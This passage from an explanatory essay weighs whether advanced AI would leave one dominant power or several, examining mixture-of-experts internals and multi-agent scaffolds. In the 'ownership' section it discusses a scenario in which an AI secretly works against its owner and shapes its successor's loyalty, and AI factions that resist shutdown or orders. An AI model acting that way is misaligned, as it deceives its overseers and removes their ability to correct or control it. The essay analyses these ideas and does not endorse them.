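How much power the rival gets from the arrangement depends largely on the last row. If five other companies sell an equally good model, the customer can switch, and the rival's refusal is an inconvenience. If nobody else can supply the skill, the rival has something to bargain with. That case had a ratio of 3 in the calculation.

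Applying the same questions to a human workshop shows that its division of labor is less internal than it appears. Smith's pin-makers followed their employer's orders, but they could quit, and they had lives and goals outside the shop. A typical subagent has much less independence than a pin-maker, although the division of labor looks the same.

### What does affect the number of powers

Polarity depends heavily on how far ahead the leader is in time and resources. In a closer race, the leader has less time to act alone. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein give an example in which the second AI starts months after the first, while an attack or a defense takes only days. With the probabilities they assign, the chance of a unipolar outcome is at least 92%.

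The value of a lead also depends on how fast AI improves. If two developers improve along the same curve, eight weeks apart, and ability doubles every 24 weeks, the leader is always about 1.26 times as capable. If ability doubles every week, the same gap makes the leader 256 times as capable. Many unipolar forecasts therefore rely on AI that improves itself rapidly. If training each successor takes three to six months, a leader with a few months' advantage may complete only one or two rounds before its rival reaches the same starting point.

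Self-improvement could speed up or run down as it goes on, depending on its returns. Lifland described to AXRP how his group models this. In the model, software efficiency is roughly how much ability developers get from a given amount of computing. When it rises tenfold, research effort rises by a factor of 10^M, because more capable AIs choose better experiments. Each further tenfold rise in efficiency needs 10^β times as much accumulated research. If R is the accumulated research and computing power stays fixed, these two relations give

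rate of growth of R ∝ R^(M/β).

Progress is faster than exponential if M is greater than β, exponential if the two are equal, and slower than exponential if M is smaller. With M = 1 and β = 2, for example, R must grow fourfold for research to go twice as fast. Nobody knows the real values with much confidence. Language models have typically needed ever larger increases in resources for equal improvements, which is some circumstantial evidence of diminishing returns, but research that AIs carry out might behave differently.

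A fast-improving leader still has to turn its lead into dominance. The quickest way may be a cyberattack that sabotages rivals' training, so a lot depends on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security. Gaining political power usually takes longer because elections are years apart. Buying enough of the world's computing to shut out every competitor would probably also take more than a few months. Lifland thinks a lead could grow through ordinary trade if better AI makes every chip more valuable to the leader, because the leader can then outbid companies with weaker AI for their chips.

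Rivals can also combine against a leader. An AI that could defeat any one competitor may still lose to three of them acting together, so a small advantage won't necessarily grow into dominance if the others see the danger early. This requires several independent parties, and splitting one of them into a thousand specialized subagents does not create another.

In Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein's analysis, the variety that matters is among competing AIs. If the competitors have different weaknesses, an attacker needs more time to plan against all of them, which makes a multipolar outcome more likely.

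### Whether ownership is the right boundary

The best reply from the multipolar side is that it may be wrong to count powers by ownership, because a company can own an AI system without controlling it. In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain has the computers and the weights, but Agent-4 secretly works against it and plans to make the next model, Agent-5, loyal to Agent-4.

In that story, however, only one party is still in charge, because the copies act together. More powers would emerge only if the parts of the system broke with one another as well as with their owner. The note that defends calling Agent-4 a single actor allows some possibility of this, since it says that medium-sized subdivisions of the collective also try to preserve themselves and expand their influence, much as human bureaucracies do. If two subdivisions wanted incompatible things and neither could shut the other down, they would be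 rivals inside one company. The note's prediction that such factions would be far weaker than in human organizations is a judgment about an imagined system.

Specialization could give a faction leverage. If only one group of agents knows how to run the power supply, the rest of the system may have to bargain with it. Human departments gain influence in the same way. An AI's owner has remedies that a human employer lacks, since it can keep backups, copy the specialists' weights and train replacements in advance. The leverage would become serious if the group controlled its own copies, or did work that nobody else understood well enough to take over.

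The boundaries of an agent may not match those of a company, either. Genewein and colleagues suggest that many AIs could form a group agent, such as a fully automated corporation, whose goals differ from those of its members. Such a group could cover part of one owner's system or extend across several. In the ending of *AI 2027* where the race continues, American and Chinese AIs agree to replace themselves with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which combines their goals. Lifland told AXRP that Consensus-1 is technically one AI but may already behave as if there were two. It might have the aims of two powers, but neither side's original AIs would survive to enforce the agreement.

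The interviewer, Daniel Filan, challenged Lifland more broadly with the view of an earlier guest, Guive Assadi, that there will be many AIs that want different things and have to trade. Assadi expects them to respect human property because each expects better AIs to come later and doesn't want to set a precedent for robbing whoever has become obsolete. If that is right, the number of AIs with separate aims matters a great deal. Lifland doubted that AIs would always expect stronger successors, since there are limits to intelligence. He also thought that a few actors might settle the direction of the future early, in which case any number of later AIs would follow from their choice.

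The four questions can accommodate most of this reply because they cover control as well as ownership. If part of a system can refuse orders indefinitely, and nobody can replace it or switch it off, it should count as a separate power once it has substantial power of its own. Suppose there is an even chance that a single owner gets ahead of all others, and that one in ten such owners then loses control to several independent factions. The probability of a multipolar outcome rises from 50% to 55%. If half of those owners lost control, it would be 75%. These figures are illustrative too, and the important one is the rate at which systems break apart. Evidence about that rate would have to come from parts that resist one another, and identical copies could resist one another just as specialists could.

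## Whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model could stand alone

A part of an AI system can hardly resist the rest if it cannot do anything by itself. The experts in an MoE model are a good test case because the word "expert" suggests specialists who could each work alone. Several developers publish the weights of their MoE models, so researchers can switch off individual experts, or delete all but a few, and measure the effect.

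### One token, four experts

Most language models are transformers, which represent each token by a list of numbers called its hidden state. The hidden state passes through a stack of layers, each with two steps. An attention step brings in information from other tokens, and then a feed-forward network transforms each token's hidden state separately. An MoE layer changes only the second step, replacing the single feed-forward network with several, called experts, and a router that chooses among them.

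The router's calculation is short. Write h for the token's hidden state. The router multiplies h by a learned matrix W, which has one row for each expert, and gets one score per expert:

s = W h

A function called softmax turns the scores into positive shares that add up to 1:

pᵢ = exp(sᵢ) ÷ Σⱼ exp(sⱼ)

The router keeps the k experts with the largest shares and drops the rest. Many models then rescale the k remaining shares so that they add up to 1 again, which gives the weights wᵢ. Each selected expert Eᵢ processes h, and the layer's output y is the weighted sum of the results:

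y = Σ wᵢ Eᵢ(h), over the k selected experts

The layer adds y to the hidden state and passes the sum to the next layer, which has its own router and experts.

Suppose that a layer has four experts, that k is 2, and that the scores for some token are 2, 1, 0 and −1:

| Expert | Score | exp(score) | Softmax share | Weight after top-2 choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 7.39 | 0.64 | 0.73 |
| B | 1 | 2.72 | 0.24 | 0.27 |
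| C | 0 | 1.00 | 0.09 | 0 |
| D | −1 | 0.37 | 0.03 | 0 |

If expert A produces (1, 0) and expert B produces (0, 2), the layer's output is 0.73 × (1, 0) + 0.27 × (0, 2), or about (0.73, 0.54). Experts C and D are not run for this token, which saves computation. The output is an adjustment to the hidden state. It is not a prediction of a word, because the model turns the hidden state into a prediction only after the last layer.

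Some models skip the rescaling and use the original shares, 0.64 and 0.24. Kimi K3, a large open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, does not use softmax. According to *GC-MoE K3* (2026), its router converts each score separately with the sigmoid function, 1 ÷ (1 + exp(−s)), and adds a correction specific to each expert before picking the top ones. The correction affects only which experts are picked, and their weights are calculated from the sigmoid values alone. In the example, those values are 0.88, 0.73, 0.50 and 0.27, so without corrections, experts A and B would get weights of 0.55 and 0.45. A correction of 0.3 for expert C would raise its value to 0.80, above B's 0.73, so the router would pick A and C, with weights of 0.64 and 0.36.

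### How the experts come to differ

Developers usually don't assign subjects to the experts. Training starts from random weights and adjusts the attention steps, routers and experts together to improve the whole network's next-token predictions. An expert's weights change mainly in response to the tokens it receives, so experts that begin nearly alike come to do different things.

Without some intervention, the router tends to send most tokens to a few experts, which improve while the others stay undertrained. Developers therefore add a load-balancing penalty to the training objective. Wang, Bhagia and Min (2026), in *EMO*, give a common version for n experts:

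penalty = n × Σ fᵢ Pᵢ

Here fᵢ is the fraction of tokens that go to expert i, and Pᵢ is the average softmax share that the router gives it. With four experts and one chosen per token, if each gets a quarter of the tokens and an average share of a quarter, the penalty is 4 × 4 × (0.25 × 0.25) = 1. If one expert gets every token and the whole softmax share, the penalty is 4 × 1 × 1 = 4. Corrections like the ones in Kimi K3 usually serve the same purpose. Training raises the correction for experts that get too few tokens.

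The number of expert calls in an answer is the number of tokens times the number of MoE layers times k, the number of experts used per token in each layer. OLMoE, a small open model from the Allen Institute for AI, has 16 layers and uses 8 experts per token in each, so a 1,000-token answer takes 1,000 × 16 × 8 = 128,000 expert calls. The model card for *Kimi K3* lists 93 layers, all but one with a router, and 16 experts per token in each routed layer, so an answer of the same length takes 1,000 × 92 × 16 = 1,472,000 calls. A typical expert call is therefore a tiny step in producing a fragment of a word, whereas a subagent may work on its piece of a task for minutes or hours.

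The word "expert" suited the original design better. In the mixtures of experts that Robert Jacobs, Michael Jordan, Steven Nowlan and Geoffrey Hinton proposed in 1991, each expert was a complete small network that gave its own answer, and a gating network learned which answers to rely on. Such an expert could have worked alone on its share of the cases. The 2017 translation system by Noam Shazeer and colleagues, which Drexler cited, instead put its experts inside a single layer of a larger network.

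Mixtral 8x7B, which the French company Mistral AI described in a 2024 paper, brought the design to many users of open-weight models. It has 47 billion parameters, with about 13 billion active for any one token, according to the survey *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026). The total is less than the 56 billion (eight times 7 billion) that a reader might expect from the name. The eight experts in each layer share one set of attention weights and everything else outside the feed-forward networks, so Mixtral contains no separate 7-billion-parameter model that could be extracted.

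### One part in 85,000

Mixtral's experts were large by today's standards. *Tying the Loop* (2026) describes a move toward more, smaller experts, from 128 per layer in Qwen3 and 256 in DeepSeek-V3 to 384 in Kimi K2, because finer combinations tend to give better results. Kimi K3 has 896. The table lists Kimi K3 and four smaller models that researchers have analyzed to see what their experts do. The figures for Qwen3-30B-A3B, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and gpt-oss-20b come from *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* (2026).

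| Model | Total parameters | Active per token | Routed experts per layer | Chosen per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 7 billion | 1 billion | 64 | 8 |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 15.7 billion | 2.4 billion | 64 | 6 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 32 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 30.5 billion | 3.3 billion | 128 | 8 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 896 | 16 |

Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the successor whose weights came out in November 2026, also has 2.8 trillion parameters.

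According to the dimensions in *GC-MoE K3*, each expert in Kimi K3 consists of three matrices of 3,584 by 3,072 numbers, or about 33 million parameters. The model has 896 experts in each of 92 layers, or 82,432 in total, and each holds about 1/85,000 of the model's parameters. Each expert is a larger share of the total in smaller models. In the 31.75-billion-parameter model that *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes, an expert has just under 10 million parameters, or about 1/3,200 of the total.

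Kimi K3's router chooses 16 × 92 = 1,472 experts for each token, which together hold about 49 billion parameters. The model card lists 104 billion active parameters, so more than half are in parts that every token uses, including the attention steps and two "shared experts" in each layer that run regardless of the router's choices.

In Kimi K3, the routed experts in a layer work on a compressed version of the hidden state. A projection they all share reduces the hidden state from 7,168 numbers to 3,584, and a second shared projection expands their combined result. An expert removed from the model would still turn 3,584 numbers into another 3,584, but neither list means anything without the two projections and the layers before and after them.

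Engineers can also change the number of experts in a model without changing its owner or purpose. *Pruning and Distilling Mixture-of-Experts into Dense Language Models* converts Qwen3-30B-A3B, which has 128 experts per layer, into a 3.3-billion-parameter model with one ordinary feed-forward network per layer. The converted model is still a language model, trained to imitate the original.

### Topics, brackets and Iranian counties

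The evidence mostly goes against a neat division of experts by subject, with one handling biology and another law, although it does not show that experts are interchangeable. A division by subject would give each expert a recognizable specialty, even though each is a tiny part of the model.

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) had a language model write a one-sentence description of each of hundreds of experts, based on the 20 passages where that expert changed the hidden state most. A second language model then used each description to distinguish passages where that expert was active from passages where other experts were. It scored above 0.8 out of 1 for most experts.

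The descriptions are often very narrow. An expert in one of OLMoE's last two layers closes brackets in LaTeX, a typesetting language for mathematics. One in an early layer completes chemical word endings such as the "-amine" in "glutamine", and another fills in rules from role-playing games, expanding "DR" to "Damage Reduction". An expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B responds to the names of Iranian provinces, counties and districts. A few are closer to what people expect of an expert, such as one that deals mostly with patents and legal documents. Herbst and colleagues conclude that experts are better described by the operations they perform than by broad subjects.

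They also checked whether an expert affects the words that its description says it should. For 30 experts in OLMoE, they had a language model write test sentences, such as one about addressing the elephant in the room, where the expert should act at "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight experts in its layer that contributed most to the target word, and often it was first. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out 80% of the time. The good evidence is the result on each expert's own sentences, because a router choosing 8 of OLMoE's 64 experts at random would leave out any given expert 87.5% of the time.

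Lasy, Cai and Ayonrinde (2026), in *RouterInterp*, found much less unity when they looked at everything the router sends to an expert. They used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a hidden state into many features that each tend to match a recognizable concept. For each expert, they took the 20 features that best predict whether the router will choose it, then sorted short descriptions of all these features into about 50 topic clusters.

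Each expert's 20 features fell into an average of 11.3 clusters in gpt-oss-20b and 10.8 in OLMoE. An expert with one subject would have all 20 in one cluster, while features scattered at random would occupy about 16.6 clusters, since some would share a cluster by chance. So a typical expert's features are more closely related than a random set but cover many unrelated topics. The method allows each feature to belong to only one expert, which might make the topics look somewhat more scattered than they are.

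The two results can be reconciled. Herbst and colleagues based their descriptions on the passages where an expert had its largest effect, while Lasy and colleagues studied what causes a token to be sent to that expert. An expert could have a large effect when closing brackets and also receive tokens from many other kinds of text, where its effect is small.

Lasy and colleagues give two reasons why training might mix topics this way. The first is that topics interfere less within an expert if they rarely appear together. An expert that handled both anatomy and disease would often have to process them at once, but anatomy and contract law can share an expert with little confusion. The second is that if the load-balancing penalty applies to a small batch of text that is all about medicine, the router can lower it only by spreading the medical tokens over all the experts.

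Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, tested the second idea with small models trained on Wikipedia articles in eight languages that use different scripts. They tried 98 combinations of balancing method, strength and scope. When they balanced the load within single sequences, the experts specialized more only if the load became less even. Balancing over up to 64 sequences at once reduced this tradeoff, so experts could specialize in one language while all of them stayed in use. The balancing method mattered much less than the scope. The mixing of topics is therefore partly a result of how developers train MoE models today, which they can change.

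### Where the specialty is stored

Even a sharply specialized expert depends on the rest of the network to recognize its specialty. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick (2026), in *The Myth of Expert Specialization in MoEs*, start from the fact that the router's scores are a linear function of the hidden state. For two tokens with hidden states h and h′,

‖W h − W h′‖ ≤ ‖W‖ × ‖h − h′‖.

The left side is the distance between the two sets of scores, and ‖W‖ is the largest factor by which the matrix W can stretch any difference between hidden states. Tokens with nearly the same hidden state must therefore get nearly the same scores, and usually the same experts. But tokens with quite different hidden states can also get the same experts. Both patterns appeared in the five models they measured.

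If an expert receives mostly legal text, it is because earlier layers have already given legal text similar hidden states. The router only uses a distinction that the network as a whole has made. In gpt-oss-20b, the first layer sends the word "apple" to largely the same experts in an everyday sentence and in computer code. The selected experts overlap less in later layers, after attention has brought in the context.

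The best evidence for real subject specialties comes from looking inside the experts. In *Understanding Mixture-of-Experts Language Models Beyond Expert Boundaries*, Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026) studied the neurons (the units within each expert's feed-forward network) of six models. They scored each neuron by how much it adds to the layer's output, including the weight the router gives its expert, on nine groups of text covering chat, mathematics, medicine, Chinese and code. For each group, they kept the top 6.25% of neurons in each layer.

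Two separate samples from the same group shared 58% to 74% of their top neurons, compared with 15% to 24% for samples from different groups and about 6% for random picks. A model clearly uses different neurons for different kinds of text. Some of the difference comes from the format of the exercise, since multiple-choice and free-answer texts about the same content shared only about 35%.

These neurons also cluster in a minority of experts. Zhou and colleagues took the neurons that made the top list for only one group and looked for experts with an unusually large share of them. On average, these made up 13% to 23% of a layer's experts and held 66% to 83% of a group's exclusive neurons. The router also sent them between 4 and 26 percentage points more of their own group's traffic than of other groups'. Domain specialization therefore partly follows the boundaries between experts, but the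 same experts also hold neurons for other domains. Extracting a model's medical knowledge would mean taking pieces from many experts in every layer, along with a good deal of other material.

### Switching experts off

Deleting experts tests more directly whether a model can do without them. In *The Illusion of Specialization*, Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026) first looked for experts that a model uses whatever the subject. They ran OLMoE, DeepSeek-V2-Lite and Qwen3-30B-A3B on questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam whose 57 subjects they grouped into nine domains. In each layer, they kept the experts that ranked among the top k in more than 80% of the domains, then selected those with the best combination of high and consistent rank.

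In the layers they report in detail, this left groups of two to five experts, which they call standing committees. The committees took between 30% and 70.5% of all routing weight. The highest share was in a late layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite, where 4 of 64 experts received most of the weight in every domain. Words such as "which", "suppose" and "the" tended to go to committee members, while technical terms went to a changing set of other experts.

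Wang, Xu and colleagues then blocked the committee in a single layer of DeepSeek-V2-Lite and gave the model the exam again:

| Layer with its committee blocked | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.39 | 0.58 | 0.03 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.36 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.59 | 0.38 |

Most of the damage is missing answers, and wrong answers hardly increase. This suggests that the model loses its ability to follow the task or the format more than its knowledge of any subject, which would fit a committee of experts that handles grammar and the structure of questions.

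Wang, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test the effect of blocking an equal number of other experts. Removing any small group of experts that carries half the routing weight might do similar harm, whether or not the group is stable. The researchers also recorded routing only at the last token of each question, where multiple-choice questions probably look much alike in every subject. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that unrelated prompts can activate nearly the same experts while a model processes them, but different experts once it starts generating text. The committees may therefore be less dominant in ordinary use than in this experiment.

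Another masking experiment has the kind of comparison that this one lacks, and it supports specialization. Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Multilingualism in Mixture-of-Experts LLMs*, identified experts in Qwen3-30B-A3B that the router uses mainly for one language. They blocked one language's experts at a time and measured accuracy on grade-school mathematics in that language and in seven others. These are the results for blocking experts in the early layers:

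| Experts blocked | Accuracy in that language before | After | Average change in the other languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | 54.8% | 6.8% | −1.6 points |
| Bengali | 84.8% | 53.6% | −2.7 points |
| Chinese | 90.0% | 84.4% | −1.3 points |
| English | 92.8% | 92.0% | −1.5 points |

Blocking the Swahili experts nearly wipes out the model's ability to do mathematics in Swahili and barely affects its other languages, so a developer could apparently remove Swahili from this model fairly cleanly. The same approach fails for English, because blocking the English experts hurts the other languages slightly more than it hurts English. In the middle layers, where languages mostly share experts, blocking the Swahili experts lowers Swahili accuracy by only 6.8 points. The model's knowledge of arithmetic seems to be largely shared across languages, so the Swahili experts probably provide access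 to that ability more than the ability itself.

Removing one skill from a model is easier than keeping only that skill. Wang, Bhagia and Min trained a standard MoE model with 128 experts per layer, and for each subject area kept only the experts that the router used most for it. Accuracy on MMLU fell by about 10 percentage points with a quarter of the experts left, and by about 15 with an eighth left. The experts used most for a subject were evidently not enough to match the full model's accuracy, even with all the attention layers still in place.

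Removing individual neurons from across the experts works better than removing whole experts. Zhou and colleagues removed the least important quarter of the neurons, taking more from some experts than from others, and six models kept 91% to 98% of their original performance on average. On one of them, GLM-4.7-Flash, this method did 2.9 percentage points better than an established method that removes whole experts. If experts were natural units of skill, one would expect removing whole experts to work better.

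### Training experts to come apart

All of these results concern models that were not designed to have separable experts. A developer who wants separable experts can assign the domains in advance. Branch-Train-MiX, a 2024 method from Sainbayar Sukhbaatar and colleagues, copies a starting model several times, trains each copy on a different kind of data, such as mathematics or code, and merges the copies into one MoE model. The copies' feed-forward networks become the experts, and the method averages the other weights. Each expert comes from a complete model that could stand alone before the merger. Some MoE models combine experts trained by different data owners.

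However, assigning experts to fixed domains can make predictions worse. In their test with eight languages, Falke and colleagues reserved four experts for each language and varied how many tokens had to go to their own language's experts. Forcing every token to do so gave worse predictions than every other option, including forcing none, because digits, punctuation and names appear in every language. Forcing about half the tokens, the ones most typical of their language, and letting the router place the others freely gave the best predictions, better than those of every fully learned router they tried.

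Wang, Bhagia and Min built EMO so that the domains emerge by themselves. The tokens in one document usually concern the same subject, so during training the router averages its softmax shares over the whole document and picks a pool of the experts with the highest averages. It must then choose every token's experts from that pool, which can differ between documents.

Suppose that, of the four experts in the earlier example, A and C have the highest averages over a document, and the pool has room for two. The token with scores 2, 1, 0 and −1 would have used A and B, but B is unavailable, so it uses A and C with weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Over many documents, this pushes experts that share a pool to learn to handle similar documents.

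To make this work, EMO balances the load over a large collection of documents, because balancing over only a few would have spread each document over many experts and defeated the purpose of the pool. Training also randomly varies the pool size, from 8 experts to all 127 that the router can choose from, because a model trained with one pool size worked poorly at others.

EMO has 14 billion parameters, about 1 billion of them active, and trained on a trillion tokens. Wang, Bhagia and Min compared it with a standard MoE model of the same design and training data:

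| | Standard MoE | EMO |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU accuracy, full model | 42.4% | 42.8% |
| Grade-school mathematics, full model | 13.9% | 12.0% |
| Loss on MMLU subjects with a quarter of the experts | about 10 points | about 1 point |
| Loss on MMLU subjects with an eighth of the experts | about 15 points | about 3 points |

The full EMO model is slightly worse than the standard model on four of the five sets of tests, so making the experts separable may slightly reduce performance. But a user can pick out the experts for a subject with as few as one to five example questions, delete the others, and keep most of the performance. The experts' specialties also look different. When the researchers grouped tokens by the experts that processed them, the standard model's groups included prepositions, proper names and definite articles, while EMO's included health, news reporting and American politics.

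The result is recent and comes from a small model. A score of 42% on a four-choice exam is well above guessing but far below what leading models get, and nobody knows whether the method would work as well in a model the size of Kimi K3. When Wang, Bhagia and Min tried to reproduce ModuleFormer, an earlier attempt with similar aims, it degraded badly with fewer than 40% of its experts. Still, EMO is good evidence that the experts in standard MoE models separate poorly because of how developers train them, not because of the layer design.

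### What a buyer would get

A single expert has no use outside the model it came from. It cannot read or write text, and its inputs are hidden states that other parts of that model produce. A separately trained model would represent the same sentence with different numbers, so a company could not improve its own model by adding one of Kimi K3's experts. Singer and Garzino Demo were right to deny that the experts in an MoE model are distinct reasoners, at least for ordinary designs.

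The smallest thing that works alone is a group of experts from every layer, together with the attention layers, routers and vocabulary that all the experts share. For EMO, an eighth of the experts plus the shared parts comes to roughly 2 billion parameters. A company could sell that as a small medical model, and the buyer could run it without the other 12 billion. The medical model would include a copy of the shared parts, so the original would be just as capable as before the sale.

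People who use the same model could also trade replacement experts. Wang, Bhagia and Min took 32 experts per layer out of EMO, trained them further as a separate model, and put them back into the full 128-expert model. The full model improved, but it did not do as well as the 32-expert model alone. If this works on a larger scale, a hospital might train the medical experts of an open-weight model and sell them to other users of that model. That would be external specialization, but the experts would be goods rather than traders.

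The experts a model depends on most are no more able to stand alone than the others. Blocking a standing committee may severely impair DeepSeek-V2-Lite, but this gives the committee no leverage, because each expert runs whenever the router selects it.

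## How multi-agent scaffolds divide work, and when that helps

Unlike an expert in an MoE layer, a subagent can work on its own. It runs on a complete model, so it can read a request, search the web, run code and return an answer that people outside the system can understand. If its owner copied the weights and tools to another data center, the subagent could do the same work there. Whether it is a separate AI in the sense that matters for power also depends on how orchestrators create subagents, what the subagents have in common, and why developers use them.

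### One run from start to finish

Claude, Anthropic's assistant, has a Research feature for questions that need many searches, and in June 2025 the company explained how it works. One test question in Anthropic's *How we built our multi agent research system* asked for every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. There are roughly 70 of them. The orchestrator, which Anthropic calls the lead agent, handles such a question in these steps (the division into seven groups is an illustration):

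1. The lead agent works out a plan and saves it outside its context window, the stretch of text that a model can take into account at once. The window held 200,000 tokens, and a long run could push the plan out of it.
2. It splits the list into seven groups of ten companies and starts a subagent for each. Every subagent gets its own prompt, with an objective, a format for the answer, advice on tools and sources, and limits on what to cover.
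3. The subagents search at the same time. Each one runs a query, reads the results, judges what is still missing and searches again.
4. Each subagent sends back a short list of names, and the pages it read along the way never reach the lead agent.
5. The lead agent puts the lists together and checks them against the plan. If there are gaps, it starts more subagents or changes its approach.
6. A separate citation agent matches the claims in the finished report to their sources. The user gets the report, and the subagents end.

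The team found the right answer, while a single agent that searched step by step did not.

How well the work is divided depends heavily on the prompts in step 2. In an early version, the lead agent gave short instructions such as "research the semiconductor shortage". One subagent looked into the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also started as many as 50 subagents for simple questions. In response, Anthropic added rules of thumb to the lead agent's prompt: one agent with 3 to 10 tool calls for a simple fact, two to four subagents for a comparison, and more than ten for complex research.

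Splitting the work among subagents also keeps the reading within each agent's context window. Suppose finding one company's board takes 10,000 tokens of reading. A single agent would have to read 700,000 tokens for 70 companies, three and a half times what fits in its window. Each of the seven subagents reads 100,000 tokens and reports back in perhaps 1,000, so the lead agent has only 7,000 tokens of results to read. Rahul Garg, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, thinks this matters more than speed in long runs, because everything in the lead agent's context competes for its attention (*The Orchestrator's Tax*, 2026). He values a subagent mainly for what it keeps out of that context, though he presents this as exploratory work based on a single incident.

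### What differs between subagents, and what they share

Subagents in the same run usually differ in their instructions, tools and context. One may be told to look for legal problems and given access to a database of court cases, while another is told to check calculations and can run code. Neither sees what the other has read unless it is passed on.

Subagents often share the same weights, so they have the same knowledge and blind spots before they read their prompts. Anthropic's multi-agent system was a partial exception, because Claude Opus 4 led subagents that ran on Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller and cheaper model also owned by Anthropic. Some swarms mix models from several companies, which raises separate questions about ownership, but their subagents still normally work on one request and draw on one customer's budget.

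This division of labor is far easier to change than the one inside an MoE layer. A router learns during training how to choose experts, and each choice applies to a single token. An orchestrator writes its assignments in ordinary language during the run, so a person can read them, and the next run can divide the same job differently.

### Agent Swarm and /swarm

Anthropic's engineers wrote instructions for delegating, whereas Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5, released in January 2026, to delegate in its Agent Swarm mode. The orchestrator creates roles for each task rather than using a fixed list. It can run up to 100 subagents, which together can make as many as 1,500 tool calls.

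Moonshot AI trained only the orchestrator with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for attempts that turn out well, and ran the subagents on frozen earlier versions of the same model. It did this because when a team succeeds, it is hard to tell whether the orchestrator divided the task well or a subagent got lucky. The orchestrator tended to do all the work itself, so training at first included a bonus for starting subagents. A second bonus, for subtasks that the subagents completed, kept the orchestrator from earning the first by starting useless subagents. Both bonuses shrank to zero during training, leaving only the reward for solving the task.

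Training also limited the length of the longest chain of work, which Moonshot AI calls critical steps:

critical steps = Σ (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent), over all stages of the run

If the orchestrator takes 2 steps and then starts three subagents that take 10, 6 and 8 steps, the stage counts as 12 critical steps, although the agents took 26 steps in all. Splitting the 10-step job into two jobs of 5 steps would bring the count down to 10, because the slowest subagent would then take 8. Splitting the 6-step job would not change the count. An orchestrator trained this way learns to start a subagent when doing so shortens the run.

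According to Moonshot AI, Agent Swarm cut running time by a factor of up to 4.5. It also raised accuracy on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web, from 60.6% for a single agent to 78.4%. However, a single agent that cleared old material from its context as it worked scored 74.9%, achieving about four fifths of the same improvement. This fits Garg's view of what subagents are for.

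Google added a similar command to Antigravity, its programming environment, in November 2026. Typing /swarm starts a group of named agents that split up a task and work in parallel, according to Google's *Swarm (/swarm)*. They coordinate on a shared message board, and a verifier checks their work. Unlike Anthropic's subagents, which reported only to the lead agent, the agents in a Google swarm can build on one another's posts before the work is finished.

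A related command, /teamwork, relies on automatic checkers that the agents cannot persuade. KIberblick's *Antigravity* (2026), a German report on the launch, describes agents that try several solutions in parallel while these checkers, called "falsifiers", check which ones work. A falsifier can be a set of software tests, a simulator or a program that checks mathematical proofs. Each agent gets only the files and tools for its part of the job, which is meant to keep it on track during tasks that last several days. When the agents rewrite a large program in another language, they can start on a module only after the modules it depends on compile, and their code must pass the original tests. They cannot fill gaps with placeholders or edit a test to make it pass.

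### Ten thousand agents on one problem

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. For about 90 years, mathematicians did not know whether a flow that starts out smooth can break down, with speeds that grow without limit in a finite time. In September 2026, agents running on an unreleased OpenAI model proved that it can, in a fluid that starts at rest and is pushed by a smooth force. This settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a one-million-dollar prize.

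OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes the run. On September 1, OpenAI started its agents on all the open Millennium problems and a few others. It divided the agents into groups whose members could message one another, and gave different groups different versions of each problem. OpenAI wanted to cover both possibilities for Navier–Stokes, so some groups tried to prove that smooth flows always stay smooth, and others tried to prove that they can break down.

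OpenAI staff reorganized the agents several times. Nearly 100 agents solved a related problem about fluids without viscosity in about 50 hours, which made Navier–Stokes look promising. The staff then moved agents over from the other Millennium problems and gave them the new result. They also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model when it became available, and used Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to collect the most useful ideas from each group and pass them to the others.

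The group that succeeded had about 10,000 agents running at once and found the proof about 88 hours after the first launch. GPT-6 Astra took another 17 hours to write and verify the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Work on Navier–Stokes took 2.7 million messages and about 130 billion output tokens. That is some 48,000 tokens per message, so the agents evidently did long stretches of work between messages.

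Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that the cost was in the "millions of dollars". The programmer Simon Willison made a rough estimate from public prices in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026). The agents produced about 300 billion output tokens across all the problems, which would cost $15 million at the rates for GPT-6 Astra, including $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Nobody outside OpenAI knows what the unreleased model costs to run.

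Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* describes the agents as both autonomous and directed by OpenAI's mathematicians. Both descriptions are fair, because the agents developed the mathematics while the staff chose the problems, the groups, the model and when to share results.

Anthropic has also run large teams of agents. In September 2026, it published the first complete formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which dozens of agents wrote. Two months later, *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Martin et al., 2026) reported that 1,000 agents had reproduced such a proof with general-purpose tools and a shared database. All 1,000 agents ran on an early version of one model.

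OpenAI does not describe any attempt to solve Navier–Stokes with a single agent, so we cannot tell how much using a team of agents contributed to its success. But speed alone would have been a good reason to use a team. At an illustrative rate of 100 tokens a second, a single agent would need about 41 years to write 130 billion tokens.

### How much of the gain is extra computing

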